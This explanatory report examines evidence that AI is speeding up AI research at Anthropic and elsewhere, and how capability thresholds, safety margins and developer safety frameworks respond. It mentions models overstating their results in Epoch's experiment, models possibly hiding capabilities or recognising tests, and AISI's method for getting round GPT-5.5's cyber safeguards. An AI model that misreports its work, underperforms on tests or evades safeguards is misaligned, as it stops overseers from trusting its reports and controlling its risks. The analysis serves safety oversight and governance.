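In November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters predicted when AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. If anything, that is a higher bar than the panel's AGI question, which requires beating a 90th-percentile professional. Yet they gave it a 35% to 65% chance of happening before 2028, while the panel's experts gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. Some of this gap comes from different conditions, since the project assumes no deliberate slowdown and the panel's question requires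 an affordable commercial product and a majority vote. But these differences can't plausibly explain a gap of more than a decade, so the two groups must also disagree about how fast AI will improve. They disagree mainly about what happens once AI does much of the work of improving AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

When people extend a trend, they assume that whatever drove it will continue at about the same rate. But AI models, unlike aircraft, now help people develop the next model by writing code, running experiments and analysing results. AI research acceleration is the factor by which this help speeds up the development of better AI. If it is growing, a forecast that extends the past trend will be too slow.

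Outsiders could only guess at this factor until Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined data on benchmarks, computing used for training, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models themselves. The data included the date each model became available to most employees, which let METR place models that Anthropic never sold on the same timeline as those it did.

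METR measured a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the ECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is now about twice as fast as before, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR team, but not all, reached this conclusion.

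The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers error in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks. With other choices the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate also depends on the comparison period, because Anthropic may have progressed more slowly than usual before late 2025. If its normal pace was 20% higher than measured, the factor falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

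With models from all developers in the data, METR got 1.4. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The index does not distinguish between these explanations. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in speed, but that the unreleased models make that account hard to sustain.

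METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The AI Futures Project used that guess to attribute a factor of 1.7 to AI, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The same calculation with the all-developer figure gives 1.3.

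That 80% is a subjective estimate that METR calls substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

Readers can't settle the matter because Anthropic's redactions cover most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR received no payment other than free use of the models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work, and it had a colleague without that conflict review this person's contribution.

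An internal Anthropic estimate supports METR's reading. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The two estimates do not come from independent data, but they agree closely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR separately judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

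### Contrary evidence from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes an October report in which Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own work and found no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had climbed steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

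AI can write most of the code without making research much faster. If coding took 40% of the time between an idea and a better model, even instantaneous coding would make the whole process only 1 / (1 − 0.4), or 1.67, times as fast. The remaining 60% would be spent waiting for training runs, interpreting results and deciding what to try.

Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to disagree with its report. In an interview The News International published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the recent gains. The situation may have changed after the report's data were collected, or he may have used the term loosely for any use of AI in research. He gave no figure, so the October report is better evidence for the period it covers.

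In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and gave them a budget of thousands of dollars for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether models can invent such a method.

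Epoch's result is compatible with METR's. Models that can't invent a method can still let a researcher test ten ideas in the time one used to take, and METR's account is mostly about this kind of help. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". OpenAI's figures on the tasks its agents finish unaided are consistent with this. Google's result conflicts with METR's more directly, because both concern the slope of an index inside a company. The two companies may differ in how they use AI or in how slow their progress was beforehand. Until a third developer publishes similar data, it is safest to treat acceleration as likely at Anthropic but unproven across frontier developers as a whole.

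### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

METR's assessment surprised some specialists. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. The AI Futures Project had published a full set of probabilities in August, so it is possible to measure how surprising the assessment was relative to its forecast.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives August forecasts of when the Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Their ranges were very wide, with Lifland's 80% interval running from June 2027 to October 2070.

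They also published a simple version of the model, which takes three inputs. Uplift, U, is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The model assumes that U − 1 doubles at a constant rate and calculates how long it will take to reach the level of an Automated Coder:

months remaining = d × log2((U_target − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time d of five months and a target uplift of 20. With these, the formula gives 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. Small disagreements about the current uplift change the date a lot. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their uplift at 4 on average, which moves the date to September 2027. METR measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 in an experiment, and starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help were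 less willing to take part and risk working without it, while the employees' estimate is probably too high.

METR then published its assessment. Even Kokotajlo's version of the full model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the assessment the biggest single influence on their new dates. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than the best human team in the world without the AI. Kokotajlo had previously given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's forecast changed even more, since he had not expected even automated programming until 2030.

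By this measure the world is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In February the group had judged AI's contribution to research to be behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate for early 2025. Nobody had measured that contribution either time, so both judgements rest on estimates that later evidence could overturn.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get the new dates. Extending the recent rate of improvement in research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the uplift reported by staff gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is led by AI gives late 2027. They also reran their August model and kept only the simulated futures with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November. The median date in those futures is February 2027, but it is later if the futures must also show an acceleration of only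 1.2-fold in May.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several start from Anthropic's own reports or from METR's reading of them. Filtering the August model is also doubtful, because the 1.7-fold acceleration that occurred had only a 4% chance under the model, so the model may be wrong. A forecaster who had thought there was a 10% chance that the model was badly built, and a 50% chance of such an acceleration if it was, should now think it 58% likely that the model was badly built. A badly built model is a poor source for a date in February. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model failed and discuss several explanations without settling on one. Their conclusion that the dates should move earlier still seems right, given METR's evidence, but how much earlier is far less clear.

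### From acceleration to a break in the trend

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning behind such dates in more detail than METR's report does. She writes that a simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. She was not involved in METR's assessment and had not seen the redacted parts. Her argument has several steps, and its conclusion is no more certain than the least certain of them.

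The argument begins with the claim that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The objections already discussed apply here: the figure is 1.4 across all developers, the earlier period may have been slow, and the benchmarks are close to saturation. A factor between 1.3 and 2 seems more defensible than exactly 2, and most of the later steps are sensitive to the difference.

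AI also has to be the main cause of the speed-up. METR's 80% is a guess whose basis the public cannot examine, and a catch-up in pretraining or a wave of hiring would produce the same curve. Those causes are temporary, since a company can apply its backlog of ideas only once. If they explain most of the speed-up, progress should fall back towards the old rate.

Cotra argues that if AI is the main cause, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capability grows through more training compute and through better methods, which Anthropic has called "compute multipliers". Suppose methods used to supply a share s of the growth, and compute grows no faster than before. For the overall growth rate to double, progress in methods has to speed up by a factor of 1 + 1/s, which is 3 if s is a half and 2.5 if s is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty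 about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

Finding better methods in turn requires both labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, with equal weights:

progress in methods ∝ (labour)^0.5 × (experiment computing)^0.5

If the computing available for experiments stays the same, a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. She raises the present figure to about 10 because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff had put their own speed-up at about 12.

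The equal weights are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on them. For a 2.5-fold speed-up in methods, a labour exponent of 0.7 implies that researchers are 3.7 times as fast, and an exponent of 0.3 implies 21 times. The polls are not reliable enough to show which is right. METR treated them as very loose evidence, and Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asked exactly what the question in an earlier staff survey was and how long people spent on it. There is a little harder evidence at the low end. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree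 with him.

Acceleration becomes a break in the trend if it compounds, with better models speeding up research that produces better models sooner. Diminishing returns work against this. Suppose a given amount of progress makes AI's help 50% more valuable but makes the next advance 25% harder to find. The pace is then multiplied by 1.5 / 1.25, or 1.2, and keeps rising. If the next advance is 60% harder instead, the pace is multiplied by 0.94 and falls. By Cotra's own reasoning, even holding progress at twice the old rate requires AI's help to keep growing. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public evidence doesn't show which case is correct.

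Finally, the compounding has to continue until AI exceeds the best human researchers. This step has the least support from data, because the measured gains come from well-specified tasks and from AI working alongside people. If humans still choose what to investigate, their pace will limit the whole process, as in the coding example. Epoch's experiment suggests that models were still poor at inventing methods in the autumn, though it tested only two models that had not seen the answer. Developers could also decide to go slower, a possibility that the AI Futures Project explicitly excludes from its dates. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to "slow the pace".

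The argument needs all five steps to hold, so doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, ends up with 17% for the whole argument. At 90% each, the result is 59%. These inputs are only illustrative, but a reader can find every step fairly plausible and still think a break in 2027 unlikely, though likely enough to include in a plan.

The November forecasts will be hard to grade directly, because no company will stop using its researchers just to test whether it needs them. Anthropic's index can serve as an indirect measure if METR or Anthropic keeps publishing it with unreleased models included. If progress compounds fast enough to produce a superhuman researcher in 2027, the index's growth should rise well above 1.9 times the old rate during the first half of the year. If growth stays near 1.9 times the old rate or falls, the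 case for 2027 will be much weaker.

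## Risk thresholds and safety margins when models keep improving

Developers have to choose safeguards for a new model before anyone knows which forecasts were right. Most leading developers have published safety frameworks, in which they describe how they will test their models and respond to the results. The main rule is usually an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer will take stated precautions before going further. These precautions can include tighter security for the model's weights, filters on users' requests, a delayed release or a pause in training.

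OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August 2026, after internal tests found significant progress in cybersecurity and in programming by agents, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The newsletter reported in its headline that the model had crossed a "critical" threshold, but OpenAI had written only that it could not rule out critical ability. A developer can commit to act once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, or to act unless tests rule that ability out. The two commitments lead to the same decision when test results are clear, but only the second requires action when they are ambiguous.

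A threshold also needs a definition that someone can check. Cotra summarises the two conditions of Anthropic's threshold for AI research, in the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026. The company must observe or expect that its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than more computing or other inputs. Google DeepMind has one threshold for automating machine-learning research and another for accelerating it. The forecasting firm FutureSearch (2026) notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as "not reached" without showing how far away they are. The firm thinks Google DeepMind remains well short of them, and gives a 31% chance that it will report a crossing before the end of 2027.

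### The argument that a model is below a threshold

A developer that releases a model without further precautions is asserting that the model is below the threshold and will stay there until the next test. The assertion needs four premises:

1. The model scored below the threshold.
2. The tests drew out the best it could do.
3. Better tools and larger budgets will not later lift it over the threshold.
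4. The model, and any successor that the same judgement covers, will not change too much before the next test.

The premises about elicitation, tools and change all allow for some error, provided the score was low enough to begin with. Suppose the threshold is an ability T and the tests put the model at s, on a scale such as the time horizon. The safety margin is the distance between them, which can be written as the ratio m = T/s. If the tests underestimated the model by a factor e, later tools and budgets add a factor u, and new versions add a factor g, the argument holds only if

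e × u × g < m

A developer knows m once it has chosen a threshold and run the tests. It has to estimate the other three.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the missing score

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to decide whether the model needed the safeguards of AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) or only those of the level below. The model would have needed ASL-4 if, among other things, it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. Automated tests could not settle whether it could, because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of them. They "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy", according to the system card, Anthropic's document on the model's tests, which The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes.

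According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had no score below the threshold, so it relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff members. They did not think the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that made this case and found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the overall argument, because AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, well before it automates the whole job.

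The miscounted answer hardly changes what the survey could show. Even if all 16 had said no, 17% of the staff could have disagreed, because a random sample of that size would miss all of them 5% of the time. With 15 answers, the same 5% chance would apply if 18% disagreed. A larger survey would reduce this sampling error but wouldn't help if most of the staff misjudged the model in the same way.

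METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic's decision therefore seems to have been right, but the best evidence for it came later. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz also approved of the release but warned that the process was breaking down and wasn't on track to give reliable answers about Opus 5. Months of uneventful public use are good evidence that a model was safe to release, but they come too late to inform the decision, and if the model were dangerous, public use would reveal it through the harm it caused.

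### Whether the tests drew out the model's best

An outside evaluator can check a developer's elicitation, but it may have to rely on the developer's own results. Before the launch of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research. Its main evidence from Anthropic was scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR also ran a few tests during ten working days of access. It was not paid for the work. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text.

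More benchmarks make the average score less noisy, but they don't correct a mistake that affects all of them. If Anthropic's testers had overlooked a better way to instruct the model, all 212 scores could be too low. Ten days is also a short time to establish that nobody could get better results from the model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Nobody has a good way to quantify either possibility, so a developer can't easily include them in the factor e.

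### Later tools and larger budgets

A test's token limit can matter as much as its instructions. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's estimate that cyber time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months applied to runs of at most 2.5 million tokens. On its simulated networks, AISI has let models use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many. A model that stays below a risk threshold at the smaller limit could exceed it at the larger one.

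GPT-6.2 Astra can now break into AISI's hardest simulated network for a median of $168. At least for simulated networks, this makes it a weak defence for a developer to say that few attackers would pay for so much computing. It is better to run the test at several budgets and see whether the success rate levels off. If it is still rising at the largest budget tried, the developer has no basis for assuming that customers who spend more will get the same result.

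A plateau is reassuring only for the tools the testers used. A new scaffold might let the same model use tokens it previously wasted, and then the curve would start rising again.

### Change before the next test

AISI's simulated networks show how quickly a claim about what models can't do may become outdated. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the first of the networks to be solved. Around the beginning of May, The Decoder reported that no model had solved Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 and Mythos had both got stuck on the ordinary IT steps that come before the control system, so their failures were weak evidence of how they would do on the later steps. Within weeks, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack.

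AISI describes both networks as small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, the much better protected network that AISI reported on in December, but both of its successors broke in. The results on the hardest network were published eight months after the first success on the small network.

Anyone who had treated one of these networks as a threshold would have had little warning, because a success rate of zero doesn't show whether a model is close to succeeding or far from it. Tests with intermediate scores are more informative but can still mislead. On one of Irregular's suites, which tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. If the threshold had been 50%, the older model would have seemed comfortably below it, and the next model would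 have exceeded it.

The judgement about GPT-5.6 Sol still holds because its results on Zero Energy remain valid, but the more general belief that frontier models couldn't break into such a network is out of date. A developer can avoid much of this problem by testing every new checkpoint before anyone, including its own staff, uses it. Assessments that cover a whole company or industry for several months don't have that option, so they need a safety margin.

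### The arithmetic of a safety margin

If ability doubles every d months, it grows over t months by a factor of

g = 2^(t/d)

If tests are six months apart, the time horizon grows 1.8-fold between them under METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time, and 3.2-fold under the 3.6-month estimate in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. The table also includes METR's January estimate of 4.3 months.

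| Time between tests | Growth if ability doubles every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 6.9-fold | 10.1-fold |

If models improve at the slowest rate, a 1.8-fold margin is enough for a developer that tests every six months. At the fastest rate, that margin would be used up in about three months, so the developer would need to test about every three months for the same margin to be enough.

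That margin covers only growth, and measurement error can require one at least as large. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) put the upper end of its interval at 2.3 times the central estimate. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a time horizon of 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, and wants to allow for an error of that size as well as six months of growth. The measured horizon would have to be below 38 hours at the slow rate (160 / (2.3 × 1.8)) and below 22 hours at the fast one. If better tools might add another factor of 1.5, the limit at the fast rate falls below 15 hours.

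METR's tasks from before November couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A developer using them with this threshold would therefore have had to act at about the point where the test stopped working, even though the threshold was ten times that limit.

Multiplying the worst plausible values in this way is cautious, because they are unlikely to occur together. The numbers also apply to time horizons at 50% success on METR's tasks, a measure that few thresholds use. Naam found slow growth in OpenAI's 80% horizon, which suggests that a margin lasts much longer for dangers that require reliable unsupervised work. That is not a safe assumption for cyberattacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one works.

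### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's August report put the company close to a threshold, a speed-up of two. The public version said only that the speed-up was below two, and METR's figure of 1.97, from the private version, is 1.5% under the threshold. The uncertainty in such estimates is far larger than that, so the data can't establish with confidence whether Anthropic had crossed it.

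According to Brinsa, Anthropic was more open about this in the private version. It thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that describing the result as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold should come well before the level at which a catastrophe becomes likely, to leave time for precautions. That time starts when a model crosses the threshold, whether or not the developer has noticed. Anthropic's report came out a month after 15 July, and METR's review followed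 on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. At the rate in METR's November update, the time horizon of the best models doubles in about 16 weeks.

Anthropic's public statements changed quickly over the same period. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers in AI research and was on the expected trend. By early November, it had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and Cotra thought it already had. These statements can be reconciled because a model can be a much worse researcher than any engineer on the staff and still double the whole company's pace, as METR had pointed out in its criticism of the Opus 4.6 report.

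Mowshowitz gives two estimates from Anthropic's system cards, one of at least 1.5 in September and another of about 1.7, before METR's figure of 1.9 in November. This apparent rise towards the threshold probably owes more to the choice of models and method than to progress over a few weeks, since METR's calculation from the August report had already produced 1.97. Cotra's reading also depends on method. METR compared the recent pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic progressed unusually fast during part of that period, the factor that counts for the threshold is lower than 1.9.

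The usual precaution of not releasing a model also does little here. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it, but was not slowing development broadly. Withholding a model stops customers from misusing it, but the company's researchers can still use it to build the next one, which is the activity this threshold concerns.

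### The delay of trials with people

For some dangers, the most direct evidence comes from trials that compare people who have AI help with people who don't. The extra success from AI help is called uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Those with AI help were not significantly more likely to complete a core set of tasks than those without it.

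The models in that trial were about eight months old when the results appeared, and about 17 months by December. Over 17 months, time horizons on software tasks grow about fivefold at METR's original rate and 26-fold at its latest one. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much models help with laboratory work, and that help may have improved much less. But the trial can't show that current models are equally unhelpful, and a new trial would face the same delay, because researchers have to recruit novices and give them time to do the experiments.

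The delay matters less for alarming results. If an old model gives novices substantial help in a trial, newer models with the same safeguards probably can too.

A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't rule out a real effect. If a trial of this size splits its participants evenly and one in ten succeeds without AI, the share succeeding with AI would have to reach about 27% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would usually miss an increase from 10% to 15%, which a safety team might still care about.

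Developers can run quicker trials by testing how well people plan an experiment. Planning takes much less time than carrying the experiment out, so these trials can finish before a release. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two in biology, in which Anthropic measured uplift on virology protocols and on a catastrophic scenario. But a good plan doesn't guarantee success in the laboratory. Slower trials of real laboratory work could help address this if they recorded why novices failed. A better-informed model may be of little use to people who failed because they lacked manual skill, but it could make a large difference to those who failed because an older model gave them bad advice.

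### Why risk does not grow in proportion to ability

Tripling a model's time horizon doesn't make it three times as dangerous. Under METR's formula for success rates, the effect can vary widely with task length. Suppose a model has a 16-hour horizon, and its odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 each time a task doubles in length. If its horizon grows 3.2-fold, its success rate rises from 92% to 97% on a one-hour task and from 12% to 27% on a 160-hour task. For an attacker who can make ten independent attempts at the longer task, the chance of succeeding at least once rises from 72% to 96%.

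Success on a task does not always lead to harm. AISI notes that its earlier test networks had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. If a real network's defenders stop most intrusions regardless of the attacker's skill, further gains in skill add little risk. But if a criminal group has money, targets and a way to get paid, and lacks only expertise, a small improvement in the model may be enough to make its operation possible.

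Safeguards can also lapse or fail, which raises the risk even if a model's abilities stay the same. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a single method that got round GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request it tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

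Risk depends on how a model behaves as well as on what it can do. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend (misalignment) from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. These incidents were evidence about how models use abilities they already have, so a capability threshold would not have detected them.

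A developer's precautions also cover only its own models, and open-weight models with similar abilities may follow within months. In AISI's tests during 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier in cyber ability, and the gap was smaller in later tests. AISI cautions that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

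## How safety frameworks and laws are revised to keep pace

A safety margin lasts only until the next test, so anyone writing a safety framework or law must also decide when that test is due. They can require tests at set intervals, or whenever computing or capability has grown by a set amount. They can also have developers report continuously, and they can revise any of these rules, since rules can go out of date. Most current rules combine several of these methods, and the mix has changed considerably since September 2023, when Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework of this kind.

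### When the next test is due

Fixed intervals are the easiest for outsiders to check, because they only need to count the months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date at most 30 days before publication. A model released just after that date could go about seven months before a report covers it. However, if Anthropic judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis on release. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days from when it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks. Outsiders can't check this deadline, because Anthropic decides when the 30 days begin.

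A fixed interval also covers more change when progress speeds up. Rules that tied tests to growth in training compute were meant to avoid this. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary of the company's 2023 rules, OpenAI was to run tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing. Anthropic's first policy set the trigger at a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at a sixfold one, and both added a test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning.

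An example in Anthropic's current policy shows how such a trigger adjusts to the pace of progress. Suppose a developer triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in one year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, effective compute doubles in 3.8 months, quadruples in 7.6 and grows sixfold in 9.8. If effective compute then doubled twice as fast, each test would come due in half the time without any change to the rule.

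Rules triggered by training compute can miss gains in capability, because capability can grow while compute hardly changes. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". It now ties tests mostly to deployment and requires them for every frontier model it plans to release, for internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and for updates with unexpectedly large gains. Anthropic's current policy has no compute trigger either.

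Continuous reporting leaves no gap between tests, but it covers only what somebody notices. Examples include incident-reporting laws and the monitors that developers run on their own agents. OpenAI added outside observers in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four organisations, including METR, work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These assessors don't have to wait for a release, but they depend on the company for access.

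### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Until 2026, Anthropic tied capability thresholds to fixed sets of safeguards, the AI Safety Levels. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of that promise in Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026. For each threshold, it now lists what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", arguing that a developer that paused alone would leave the lead to those with the weakest protections.

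Anthropic's plans for itself can differ considerably from its recommendations to the industry. For a model that could help a well-resourced team develop novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons, applied to more kinds of request. It recommends that the industry make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to bypass safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic makes a firmer promise for the case where it has a model past its threshold for automated research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

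The threshold for automated research has changed. According to Anthropic's version history, a revision in March 2025 split it in two, with the lower level set at fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had trouble ruling out that level for Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, and version 3.0 followed two weeks later. The July version has no entry-level threshold. Its threshold is met if a model can replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the rate of progress. An April update clarified that the rate refers to progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

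Anthropic has also been fairly open about failing to meet its own rules. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning. Its first policy had also required a buffer, so that a model that passed would stay below the threshold even if effective compute grew sixfold. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed the tests in one domain to show this, and that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. In response, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and changed the policy's wording on the buffer.

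### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded each model low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or lower. Testers determined the grade by running the same capability tests before and after adding safeguards.

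In *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI called this use of capability tests flawed and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard. It also reduced the grades to two thresholds, High and Critical, which are now based on what a model can do before safeguards are applied. A model with High capability may go on sale once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient.

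The 2025 version made the Critical threshold easier to reach for cyber ability and harder to reach for AI research. In 2023, Critical cyber ability included finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires this only for many hardened, critical systems in the real world. In AI research, one 2023 example of Critical ability was a model that could, by itself, find and validate a way to halve the computing needed for training. Since 2025, the model must either be a superhuman research agent or bring about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

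The fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's threshold is far higher than the twofold one in Anthropic's. A company working at 1.9 times its earlier pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, would be just short of Anthropic's threshold but far below the speed-up in OpenAI's. A reader told only that neither company has "crossed its threshold" therefore does not learn much about how the two compare.

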